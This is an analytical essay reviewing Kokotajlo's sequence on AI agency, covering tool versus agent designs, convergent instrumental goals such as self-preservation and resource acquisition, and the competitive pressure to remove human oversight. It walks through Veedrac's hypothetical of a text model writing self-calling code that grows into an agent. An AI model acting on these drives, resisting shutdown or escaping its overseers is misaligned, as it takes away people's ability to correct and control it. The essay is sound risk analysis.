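# Daniel Kokotajlo's sequence "Agency: What it is and why it matters"

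## The question the sequence set out to answer

*Agency: What it is and why it matters*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a sequence of six blog posts on why AI systems that pursue goals would be powerful and why we should expect such systems to exist. The posts came out between late 2021 and June 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI. Kokotajlo wrote one of the posts with Ramana Kumar. When the sequence began, he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London nonprofit concerned with the worst outcomes advanced AI might bring, whose *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists him as one of its three research leads.

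The best-known argument that advanced AI could be dangerous starts from the claim that certain things are useful to a system with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, and gaining money, computers or influence. These are called convergent instrumental goals, "instrumental" because they are means to something else and "convergent" because very different final goals lead to them. A machine for proving theorems and a machine for selling shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its job if somebody switched it off. So a capable system with a badly chosen goal has a reason to resist correction and gather power, even if nobody designed it to be hostile. The usual lists of these goals come from Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", and Kumar and Kokotajlo worked from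 both in their 2021 post *P₂B*.

All of this depends on the first step, that an AI system has goals and acts in the world to pursue them. Omohundro made this part of his definition of artificial intelligence, and most of the rest follows if we accept that definition. But a program that translates Portuguese is intelligent in some sense, and it has no evident use for self-preservation. Kokotajlo wrote the sequence in response to people who said that the standard arguments had a gap here, because nobody had explained why we should expect AI systems with goals of their own. He described his posts as a pontoon bridge across the gap.

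### Tools and agents

A route planner such as Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. It is a tool AI, a system that answers, predicts or advises while people decide and act. A self-driving car also scores routes, but it then drives the one it selects. Before Kokotajlo gave the word "agent" his own definition, it commonly meant a system like this, which carries out the action it has selected.

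Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the route planner to make the case for tools. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build safe AI agents. In the part that circulated as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that agents and tools differ in one instruction. Both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. An agent is then instructed to perform that action, while a tool is instructed to show the user a summary of the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives that also scored well. Programmers can leave out the instruction to act wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought they could do so in nearly all modern software. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the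 quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its top answers with a score beside each.

The appeal of this design is that users could trust the tool not to deceive them. Neither of its two instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so misleading the user would serve no goal, though the tool could still be wrong about the traffic. Karnofsky added that a general-purpose AI running this way could help people work out how to make agents safe before they built any.

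He also considered the reply that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He did not really dispute it, but answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not stop to apply a theory of safe AI either, so the remedy was security against such people. That may be right as a criticism of the Singularity Institute, but it does not refute the prediction. Agents could still outcompete tools, even if tools were possible, useful and safer.

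Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Part of the reply discusses the safety problems raised by showing the user a plan, a step that sounds harmless. When a chess program recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a search tree with billions of branches. When an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check the claim. The designers therefore have to specify what makes a good explanation, and Yudkowsky thought the obvious specifications would go wrong. For example, an AI that picks explanations for their accuracy alone might drive a patient to suicide by saying that death is certain, since the suicide would make the prediction true.

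In the rest of his reply, he pointed out that most of the software people build does not advise anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and nobody designs factory robots as bracelets that blink to tell workers how to move. Programs that consult their users seem typical because they are the ones users see.

### Why a tool might lose

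Yudkowsky's examples show that people often prefer software that acts, but not that this will hold for the hard decisions people still keep for themselves. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern tried to give the general reason in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was online by 2017. Kokotajlo said it inspired his views more than anything else.

Half of Gwern's case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay. With that oversight in place, improving the program can at most double its speed. If the program's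 own half of the work became a hundred times faster, the overseer would account for 99 per cent of the remaining delay. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, and at some point an owner might accept an AI that is worse in other respects if it needs no overseer.

Gwern found a historical example in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players, who were often not grandmasters, let programs do most of the playing and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, human error increasingly decided games, sometimes through a click on the wrong square, and players contributed less beyond preparing openings in advance. The example is a good illustration, but chess is an easy case for the argument because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees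 on what counts as winning, so people don't have to specify the goal.

The essay also makes the less obvious argument that agents should be better than tools at learning and inference, the tasks tools are meant for. A system that can choose actions can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question, when to consult an outside database and what experiment to run next. In statistics, for example, a trial that tests its hypothesis as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. Gwern added a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only reporting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses.

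That guarantees the agent at least a tie. The size of its lead is an empirical question, and so is how much damage it would do while exploring. Another difficulty is that many of Gwern's "actions" happen inside the computer. A program that selects its own training examples is very different from one that runs a company, and a defender of tools could welcome the first and forbid the second. Karnofsky had allowed his tool a fixed set of safe actions for gathering data, with more freedom as particular steps proved reliable. The economic argument is a stronger objection to his position because it applies to the decisions he wanted to leave to people.

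Tools might also become agents less directly. *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, considers a tool that must find the best plan for some goal using whatever its owner has available, including the AI itself. For many goals, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, perhaps as a side effect of something complicated enough that nobody notices. One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do a finite job and stop would not create such an agent. But a tool can suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop as instructed. Other commenters asked where tools end and agents begin, and were told that the concepts are clear at the extremes and muddled in the middle.

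### A future of services

The most developed alternative to a world of powerful agents is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky had defended a way of running one very capable AI, but Drexler questioned whether there would be a single such AI. He set out his argument step by step in slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). He argued that AI systems are products of research and development, and that they perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI will come to automate it and then help improve AI technology. This will produce a growing range of services that eventually covers more or less anything people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler defined general intelligence as this ability to develop new services, which belongs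 to the whole system and doesn't have to be found in any single mind.

Drexler gives translation as one example of a service. It could become far better than any human translator's work and still be a bounded task. Agents still exist in his account, but as one class of product among others, without a special role. People had expected a general-purpose agent to matter because it could take on any task and improve itself. On Drexler's account, automated development provides both abilities sooner and gives people more places to inspect what is going on. He also partly answered the argument from speed, arguing that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, so oversight need not slow the research. He acknowledged that applications that act on the world raise different concerns, and Gwern had relied on such applications, including trading and warfare.

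Drexler did not think services would be inherently safe. One risk he listed was that they could make dangerous general-purpose agents easier to develop. This makes it harder to use the services model to dismiss the worry about agents, since they could arrive later, in a world much better equipped to build them. Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but that he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Kokotajlo was blunter and called the vision "a beautiful fantasy". He expected plenty of AI services, but he also expected AI agents alongside them, and the agents worried him. One reader doubted that the two men disagreed this much, because Drexler was arguing about agents with goals that range over large parts of the world, while Kokotajlo was using the word more broadly.

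### What Kokotajlo proposed to show

Shortly before the sequence began, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) made the question more exact by breaking the case for catastrophe into six premises, so that readers could see which ones they doubted. The premises concern what he called APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system is advanced in that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It plans as an agent does, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It is strategically aware in that its model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. A self-driving car plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers lanes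 and pedestrians, not political influence.

Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems once people can. He gave it a probability of 80 per cent, which Kokotajlo thought was too low. Kokotajlo wrote the sequence largely to explain why, and he states two conclusions in its introduction.

One claim is that when people become able to make human-level AI agents, those agents will be able to beat the human-tool hybrids of the time in every important competition. A human-tool hybrid is a person or organisation that stays in charge of decisions and uses AI tools to help make them or carry them out. Kokotajlo used "important competitions" to mean contests for money, power, knowledge, the best technical performance and control of the future. This claim is much stronger than Gwern's, which predicted steady pressure towards agents but granted that law, or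 fear of rare disasters, might slow or stop their adoption. A single important contest in which human judgement kept its value would refute the claim as Kokotajlo stated it.

The other conclusion is that some plausible ways of training AI will produce agents even when the designers don't intend to. If so, a company can't avoid agents just by deciding to build tools. Karnofsky's proposal assumed that the programmer writes the final instruction and can choose "display" over "execute". Developers who train a system on data and rewards don't write its instructions that way, so they may never get to make that choice.

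Kokotajlo spread the argument over these posts:

| Post | Date | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Agency: What it is and why it matters* | 4 December 2021 | Introduces the gap, the two conclusions and the earlier literature |
| *P₂B: Plan to P₂B Better* (with Ramana Kumar) | Late 2021 | Treats the convergent instrumental goals as forms of one aim, more and better planning |
| *Agents as P₂B Chain Reactions* | 4 December 2021 | Defines agents as self-sustaining loops, by analogy with fire |
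| *Interlude: Agents as Automobiles* | Late 2021 | Answers Carlsmith's doubts about whether agents would be useful |
| *Gradations of Agency* | 23 May 2022 | Ranks kinds of algorithm on six levels |
| *Why agents are powerful* | 6 June 2022 | Draws the conclusions, and adds an argument about AI takeover |

The sequence is dated by its introduction, but the post that argues for its conclusions appeared six months later. Kokotajlo may have left the Center on Long-Term Risk by then. The center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) puts his departure "early in the year" in the main text and in mid-2022 in a footnote.

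Kokotajlo had the ideas for about a year before he started the sequence. He had given up on turning them into rigorous research and planned to write them up over a couple of weekends. By May 2022 he had given the sequence lower priority because other people were writing good work along similar lines. He named two pieces, one of which was Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). He had suspected from the beginning that agents might be a special case of a broader class of powerful optimising systems. Yudkowsky and others had tried to describe this class, and he thought they were probably right. He kept working with the narrower idea because he understood it better. In the last post he called his theory "a beta version at best" and said that he had offered analogies, intuitions and models, but nothing close to a proof or a decisive experiment.

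## What the sequence means by an agent

Kokotajlo's definition of an agent starts from planning. In *P₂B*, he and Kumar define planning as using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, then taking the actions with good predicted consequences. Their central example is a procedure that imagines the results of each available action, scores them and picks the best. Unlike most people, they count carrying out the plan as part of planning, so a self-driving car plans in their sense but a route planner that only displays a route doesn't. Their definition of planning therefore already includes Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents.

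In other respects the term is very broad. A planner can skip much of the calculation and use rules of thumb, for example to decide which decisions are worth calculating. A footnote extends the term to systems that consist only of rules of thumb, provided they behave as if they were calculating consequences in some relevant range of environments. According to the sequence, such a system would probably be more brittle, so it would behave like a planner in fewer places. The sequence says its definition of an agent will resemble the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can treat a thing as having beliefs and desires whenever that helps us predict what it does. Whether something plans therefore depends on its behaviour, and its internal workings could be almost anything.

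### Planning to plan better

Kumar and Kokotajlo argue that most good plans include steps that improve later planning. For example, someone walking through a building while reading a phone glances up before reaching the door, to see where the handle is and plan how to grab it. Kumar and Kokotajlo put the common form of these steps as a maxim, "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal." They call following it P2B, which stands for "Plan to P2B Better". The name contains itself because the improved planner will in turn plan to improve.

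An agent can follow the maxim in three ways. The shoe-selling machine from earlier could become a better planner by collecting sales figures or running a faster algorithm. It could get better options to plan with, such as money or a warehouse. Or it could get more planners working on selling shoes by hiring staff or building a successor.

The familiar convergent instrumental goals then become special cases. Self-preservation keeps an existing planner running. Goal preservation keeps it working towards the same end. If a machine that plans to sell shoes comes to prefer selling hats, there is one fewer planner working to sell shoes. Resource acquisition lets the planner take more effective actions. The sequence classes creativity and the efficient use of resources as self-improvement, which makes the planner better. Omohundro's warning about systems that corrupt their own measure of success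 also fits, because such a system has stopped planning towards the original goal.

According to the sequence, P2B matters because it makes planning self-correcting. A planner may have an inaccurate model of the world, too few actions to choose from, or a slow way of comparing them. If it can recognise these as obstacles, it can plan to remove them.

The obvious objection is that all this is true by definition. If "planner" covers anything that behaves like one, and "better" covers anything that brings the goal closer, then every useful preparation is an improvement in planning. "Agency: What it is and why it matters" grants most of this. It offers the reduction as a useful frame for later questions about agency, and says that more detailed lists of instrumental goals are useful too. That is a fair defence of a definition, but the reduction gives no evidence that any particular machine will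 seek money or power, because it would hold even if the most useful preparation were nearly always something as minor as a glance at the door.

The maxim also assumes that "your goal" refers to something. One reader asked about a mind containing two parts that have different goals and could both gain by trading with each other. The reply was that such a trade is a kind of self-improvement if it serves the overall goal, and otherwise isn't instrumentally useful. So P2B describes a system that already has a fairly definite goal, and we can't use it to determine whether a given system has one.

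Another reader imagined a lookup table that lists the best action for every possible situation. The table can't improve its planning, because its entries never change. Yet the best actions would often include staying alive and gaining power, so a system could pursue the usual instrumental goals without P2B. Someone replied that the table is a planner under the sequence's definition because it acts like one, and that it plans better whenever its actions put it in a better position. This defends the claim, but "better planning" then means little more than "better prospects", because the way the table chooses actions stays the same.

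In practice nobody could write the table. In a September 2021 discussion of AI risk with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that a simple goal requires complicated behaviour in a complicated world, so a book of rules that worked as well as a mind with a goal would need a physically unmanageable number of entries. Kokotajlo thought this underrated books of regulations, which work surprisingly well in real offices. But people in those offices use their own judgement where the rules have gaps, and a lookup table has nobody to do that.

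A commenter also asked why planning should come first. Kumar and Kokotajlo treat money as a means to better planning, but we could equally treat better planning as a means to getting and using money. The commenter suspected that this was nitpicking, and it is for the list of instrumental goals, which contains the same items either way. The order matters more for a definition of agency, because it determines whether something that gathers resources without planning can be an agent, a question on which Kokotajlo changed his answer during the sequence.

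Another danger is that a machine could keep improving its planning forever and never act on its goal. The authors replied that a planner should act directly whenever an obvious action leads to the goal, and that realistic planners can watch for such chances while they prepare. A reply in the comments made the stronger claim that for almost all goals, the best approach is to focus mostly on P2B and only occasionally spend a tiny amount of effort on the goal itself. That can't be right for easy goals, such as boiling an egg, but it is more plausible for goals that are far out of reach. In the last post, Kokotajlo limited a similar claim to sufficiently challenging goals.

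The authors accepted that a system could come to value means such as power and knowledge for their own sake, as some people do with money. They credited Ngo with the point that this could happen in a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Power and knowledge are useful in so many environments that they are probably useful in the training environment too, so training may produce a system that values them directly.

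### Agents as chain reactions

A planner that follows the maxim successfully is better placed to follow it again. Kokotajlo defined an agent as the resulting P2B chain reaction. He compared it to fire, in which heat, fuel and oxygen produce more heat, which reaches more fuel. An agent starts with some data, knowledge, money and power, and a system that senses, learns and plans. The senses supply data, the learner turns the data into a model of the world, and the planner uses the model to choose actions. Those actions bring in more data, and often more money and power, for the next round.

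These quantities needn't all rise every time. A company that pays for a customer survey has less money afterwards but more data. The process is a chain reaction because the gains feed back into the system that produced them. Kokotajlo also thought the loop's generality mattered a great deal. Vinegar and baking soda react vigorously for a moment, but fire is far more important because it can spread through so many kinds of fuel. He argued that sensing, learning and planning together form a similarly general loop.

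Kokotajlo knew that his sense of "agent" wasn't quite the usual one, and said he would appropriate the word until someone pushed back. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper on what the term can mean for artificial systems, stays closer to ordinary usage by treating agency as the capacity to act on the world, and on or with other agents. A robot lawnmower has some of that capacity. In Kokotajlo's sense it is only minimally an agent, because it may use what it has learned about the lawn to plan its next pass but never gains much more than a map.

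The lawnmower also shows a difficulty with the definition, which is broad enough to cover both glancing at a door handle and accumulating a fortune. A self-driving car goes round the loop many times a minute, since each new camera image improves its next decision, but nobody expects it to seek political power. So we could find P2B loops in every useful machine without finding any dangerous ones. Kokotajlo's later conclusions require loops that run for a long time and can acquire many kinds of resources.

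### Six levels

In the fifth post, Kokotajlo indirectly addressed how much planning such a loop needs by ranking families of algorithms on six levels, an idea he got from something Dennett had written. Each level takes more computation than the one below it and, if it works properly, handles a wider range of situations.

Kokotajlo illustrates the lowest levels with a creature that meets red things, which it should avoid, and green things, which it should approach. At Level 1 the creature does what worked for its ancestors, so it flees red and approaches green from birth. If it drifts into a bay where the green things sting, it will keep swimming into them all its life. At Level 2 it does what has worked in its own experience. It reacts at random at first, then uses memory and a sense of reward to learn which colour to avoid. Learning this takes a few stings, and one of them might kill it.

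At Level 3, the creature watches others like itself and copies the successful ones, so it can learn from a neighbour's sting. To do this, it has to judge which creatures resemble it and which situations resemble its own. Copying won't help if the creature finds food inside a ring of stinging things, an arrangement none of its neighbours has faced. At Level 4, it can imagine going over the ring or waiting for the current to open a gap, then choose the plan with the best imagined result.

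Before Level 5, evolution or a programmer fixes how many plans the creature considers and how long it thinks about each. At Level 5 the creature learns this from experience. It might learn not to deliberate for long near something that stings, and that a familiar route needs no thought. Kokotajlo's own example is brushing your teeth, which you might plan carefully the first few times and then do on autopilot. At Level 6 the creature can also copy the way a successful neighbour thinks, or predict that a new way of thinking would work better and adopt it.

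Kokotajlo did not claim that the list ended at Level 6 or was the best way to divide up algorithms, and readers disagreed about where to put things on it. One reader put most humans at Levels 4 to 5, the game-playing program AlphaZero at Level 5, and the language model GPT-3 at Level 4 when suitably prompted. Kokotajlo had assumed that humans were at Level 6, though he thought they did most of their thinking at lower levels. They disagreed because the reader took the wording of Level 6 to require both imitation and imagination, while Kokotajlo meant that either was enough.

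Kokotajlo gave an example from his own reading. He had learned about maximising expected utility from books and begun to use it, which was imitation. Later he met cases in which the method seems to go wrong, worked out how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and decided to keep it with some changes. The reader replied that many more people could manage the imitation than the imagination, and Kokotajlo agreed that the level should be split. I think the split matters especially for AI, because a system that learns to reason from human writing has a huge number of examples to imitate, but imitation alone gives it no obvious way to improve on them.

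The ranking also ties agency to capability. Kokotajlo claimed that if you keep demanding faster learning and higher scores in a wider range of environments, you move up the levels until you reach agents. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as independent of intelligence and propose to measure and control it directly in systems built on large language models. Ngo similarly argued to Yudkowsky that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do while being much less agentic. He cited GPT-3, which could do a good deal of reasoning without being much of an agent. If they are right, a regulator could limit a system's agency without reducing its intelligence. On Kokotajlo's ranking, limiting agency would also make the system less general.

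Part of this dispute may be verbal, because a company can restrict what a Level 6 system may do without changing how it thinks. The dispute would be easier to settle if Kokotajlo had said how to measure a system's level. The preprint *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* tries to supply a related measure. Systems in its lowest class turn inputs directly into outputs with no memory, and the next class adds internal states that carry memory. That is roughly the step from Level 1 to Level 2. But the hierarchy provides only a necessary condition, so a system could meet it and still not be an agent.

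### Loops without a planner

Imitation is a hard case for Kokotajlo's original definition of an agent. A Level 3 creature that copies successful neighbours will store food where they store it and move when they move, so it gathers resources much as a planner would. It falls behind only where it has no good examples to copy. Kokotajlo could have kept the definition and reserved the word "agent" for Level 4 and above, but in the last post he loosened it. He now thought the important thing was any self-sustaining loop that consumes resources such as data, money and political power and spreads to acquire more of them. He expected planners to direct the really big loops, and algorithms of Level 6 or higher to direct the very biggest.

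His earlier choices had pushed him towards defining agents by their resources. *P₂B* treats anything as a planner if it behaves like one in some relevant range of environments, and an imitator passes that test wherever it has good examples. So either the imitator is a planner, and Levels 3 and 4 are less distinct than they look, or a system's internal workings matter after all. Defining agents by their resources avoids this problem, but it also concedes a good deal to the commenter who thought resources were as basic as planning.

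But the looser definition would also count some strange things as agents. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency*, a LessWrong post about the parts that make up an agent, tests proposed definitions by asking whether they would class a black hole as one. A black hole pulls in matter, which strengthens its pull. Kokotajlo's loops take in things that are useful for almost any goal, but this doesn't exclude a black hole, because matter and energy are useful in that way too. A savings account that reinvests its interest is even harder to exclude.

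Neither of these has a goal, and I think that is the main drawback of the change. The usual reason for expecting an AI to resist being switched off depends on the AI having a goal, so it doesn't apply to a loop without one. The looser definition may well be better for working out what will grow, but I would keep the planner definition for predicting what a system will do when somebody tries to stop it.

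### Optimisation as the danger

As Kokotajlo suspected from the start, agents may be only one case of the powerful optimisers that worried Yudkowsky. In his talks with Ngo, Yudkowsky described the dangerous thing as a kind of search. If *R*(*x*) is the result of doing *x*, and *S* scores results, the search looks for an *x* that makes *S*(*R*(*x*)) high. He argued that since a person can get food in quite different environments, some of what goes on inside people must amount to a search for movements that end in food. People do this imperfectly, but he thought their actions work only insofar as they resemble such a search.

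This description doesn't mention resources, and the search need not belong to the system that acts. In a conversation in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI that makes the decisions. If you ask an oracle that only prints plans for a very powerful plan, you still have to specify a search that avoids plans that would kill everyone, which is hard. In *The ground of optimization*, an essay Kokotajlo listed as related work, Alex Flint's "optimizing system" includes both the thing being optimised and whatever optimises it, so a house under construction belongs to the same system as its builders. Flint considered this class larger than that of goal-directed agents but smaller than that of all AI services.

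Veedrac makes the case with a story about an AI that predicts text. It has no goals and no memory between runs, and each run gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program that would ask the AI for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. The owner declines to run the program. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the owner had run it. Copies of the program rewrite one another, keep shared records and shut down the less organised copies, until together they form something very like an agent.

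Much of that second half is speculative, and Veedrac allows that the code might have crashed. The first half requires much less speculation. The model had no wish to become an agent, and nobody had trained it to produce one. It had learned to give good answers, and a program that pursues the goal by itself is a good answer to the question. The LessWrong post about tools becoming agents had made a similar point, but Veedrac's conclusion is broader. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model. If the owner wants only advice about a paperclip factory, the advice might include a dangerous new technology.

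Yudkowsky's and Veedrac's views differ slightly. Yudkowsky is concerned with systems that search. In Veedrac's story, the search that matters happened during training, and the finished model just has high "optimality", which is roughly how close its answers come to the best possible ones. A best-fit line on a chart also has optimality, although it doesn't search for anything.

Veedrac still expects agents to be the usual means of disaster, so the essay challenges Kokotajlo's theory less than its title suggests. The two differ more over what would make us safe. If the danger comes from self-sustaining loops, refusing to build them removes most of it, but if it comes from very good answers to very general questions, a ban on agents helps only until somebody acts on one of the answers. I find the essay persuasive about the limits of a ban, but its broader concept is harder to use. Plenty of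 optimisation is harmless, such as airline scheduling, and Veedrac doesn't say how good or general a system has to be before its answers become dangerous. People could at least watch for a loop that gathers money and computers.

Kokotajlo's comments on the 2021 talks suggest another reason he kept his focus on agents. He agreed with Yudkowsky's overall position but thought the discussion was too much about plans and too little about agents. He thought an oracle whose plans people carry out was a good illustration of how the problem arises, but he expected the real situation to be worse because people would hand the work to autonomous AI agents.

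## Why agents would be built and would outcompete people with tools

Kokotajlo expects people to hand the work to autonomous agents. This prediction combines three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that people will have reason to build agents. The second is that training for power and generality will produce agents unless someone works to prevent it. The third is that people who keep the decisions and use AI as a tool will lose to agents that work without them. Strong sales of AI agents would support the first claim. They wouldn't show that agency arises by accident, because the companies trained those products to act, and they wouldn't support the third claim, because the buyers may still be contributing to the work.

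### Reasons to build agents

Carlsmith gave an 80 per cent chance that people would have strong incentives to build APS systems, assuming such systems had become possible and affordable. His main reason was that they would be useful. Tasks like selling a product or running an experiment involve using a model of the world to choose actions, often in situations too new for trial and error. He also counted it as an incentive if training an agent turned out to be the cheapest way to get some other ability. Similarly, if flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to be flammable.

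The other 20 per cent came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't that useful together, even for tasks that seem to need them. Carlsmith distrusted arguments that a machine will need an ability because people use it for the same task, which he thought had a poor track record. Driving, for example, seems to require a broad understanding of the situation, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little. Collections of specialised systems might do most such tasks instead. He imagined replacing a chief executive with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would call the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides it into tasks. He noted, though, that the four programs together would plan and be strategically aware, even if none of them was trying to run a company. So the example is a better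 argument against unified agents than against agents in general.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy to automobiles. He imagined a forecaster in the early days of steam asking whether people would want machines that move themselves, and rewrote Carlsmith's doubts to fit. In his version, existing engines were stationary partly because they were too heavy and weak to move themselves, but perhaps also because stationary engines would matter most to the economy. Kokotajlo thought a forecaster who heard these doubts could still have been more than 90 per cent confident in automobiles. He also listed cases where the distrusted kind of argument had worked. For instance, warehouse automation did come to involve robots that move around, and cruise missiles fly without people steering them.

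A reader objected that Kokotajlo was underrating hindsight, because the case against cars looks weak now that we know they spread everywhere, whatever its merits at the time. The reader added that Carlsmith's numbers allow for such cases, since somebody who gives these doubts a 20 per cent chance of being right expects them to be wrong four times out of five. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant the analogy defensively, to show that confidence above 90 per cent can be reasonable despite such doubts. His other example was a forecaster in 1950 judging whether portable computers would be useful in war. The reader pointed out that a central computer could have done the calculations and sent out the results, and Kokotajlo withdrew the word "portable". The reader still doubted that anyone could have justified 90 per cent from what people knew then. Kokotajlo conceded that this part of his argument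 would not persuade readers who don't share his intuition about the historical cases.

Kokotajlo's better argument, which he credited to Gwern, is that some of the tasks people want to automate are agency tasks, so whatever performs them is an agent by definition. His example was gathering data, learning a general model of the world from it, planning how to achieve some result, and carrying out the plan. People could still automate every step except the last, as Karnofsky wanted, so the argument also requires that they want the last step done for them.

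AI companies evidently do build and use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. It also reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the cost of some researchers' coding agents at up to $23,000 a day.

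It is less clear that these agents are fully APS systems, because they know about power but we can't easily tell how much they use that knowledge when they plan. Carlsmith had remarked that training a system on huge amounts of internet text is unlikely to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. Kokotajlo was right to give a probability above 80 per cent on the narrower question of whether people want AI that plans and acts.

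### Agency that nobody asked for

Kokotajlo claimed that selecting for fast learning and high scores across many environments eventually produces agents. He allowed that powerful non-agents were possible, but only if somebody did something "clever and costly" to get them. He stated the claim as a conjecture that, with a large enough budget of complexity and computation, the most powerful and general algorithm is an agent.

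Natural selection gives the idea some support, since it favoured whatever reproduced and this eventually led to people who plan. Carlsmith thought something similar could happen in a system that learns to predict text. If the system became sophisticated enough, it might make and carry out plans internally, and its designers might be unable to tell.

But much depends on what the system is scored on. The environments Kokotajlo had in mind score a system on the results of its actions, so a broad set of them already rewards acting well. A text predictor is scored on guessing the next word of a passage that somebody has already written, so planning may help it guess, but it gains nothing by changing the world.

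The history of language models doesn't fit the conjecture very well. Companies trained large models to predict text and got systems that knew a great deal but did little by themselves. They then paid extra to turn the models into agents, by training them on tasks and giving them tools, rather than paying to keep them from becoming agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has to combine each model with a "scaffold", software that supplies tools and manages the model's interaction with them. Kokotajlo could reply that the early models weren't powerful enough, or that the extra work was small because the models had already learned most of what an agent needs.

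Lindsey and colleagues found a modest case of planning as a by-product in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhymes internally before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed its representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Presumably nobody set out to teach the model to plan its rhymes. However, the plan extended only to the end of the line, and a model can plan a line without having any goal outside the poem.

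Researchers could test Kokotajlo's claim by training a system only to predict, then checking whether it pursues the same outcome across unrelated tasks, even when doing so makes its predictions less accurate. Consistency matters because a predictor also learns to imitate people who have goals, and will sound like an agent whenever the text requires it. They could then train a second system with the same amount of computation while penalising it for pursuing outcomes in this way. Kokotajlo's conjecture implies that the second system would be less capable, and that the gap would widen as both grew. A commercial agent can't be used to test the claim, because its developers intended it to act.

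*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI". Knowing its cost would help in comparing non-agentic systems with agents. The system has a world model that produces theories to explain the available data, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts work with probabilities, so the system can consider several theories without committing to one. It is meant to explain the world, whereas today's chatbots learn to imitate and please people.

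Such a system could help scientists directly, but Bengio and colleagues also wanted to use it as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. The plan allows for people building agents, so the evidence from the market doesn't count against it. It also avoids most of the delay that made Gwern doubt human oversight, because no person has to approve each step. But a non-agent may not be good enough to judge a very capable agent. If Gwern was right that acting helps a system learn, the guardrail may fall behind the agents it checks.

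### The person as passenger

Kokotajlo expected agents to outcompete people with AI tools, even as the tools improve, because agents can use the same tools. He argued that an organisation with a person in its decision loop differs from an AI agent only in what the person does there, and that AI will eventually do that part faster and better. In his analogy, a dirt bike relies on its rider's strength and balance, but more powerful vehicles carry their passengers as dead weight. A person can still benefit from such a system, but it is then an AI agent working for a person rather than a human-tool hybrid.

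The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that AI will do the human part better. As one reader observed, an AI that does everything people do, faster and better, is superhuman by definition. The conclusion therefore holds "in the limit", a phrase Kokotajlo used in the last post. His introduction made the stronger claim that agents would win the important competitions once people could build human-level ones. But an agent that only equals people overall could still lose to a person with good tools who is better at a few things that matter.

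Kokotajlo, like Gwern, uses chess as an analogy. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, people working with chess programs remained stronger than programs alone for years, until second-guessing the programs began to do more harm than good. Chess therefore supports his prediction about the long run, but it counts against the idea that a person working with a machine loses to the machine alone as soon as it matches the person.

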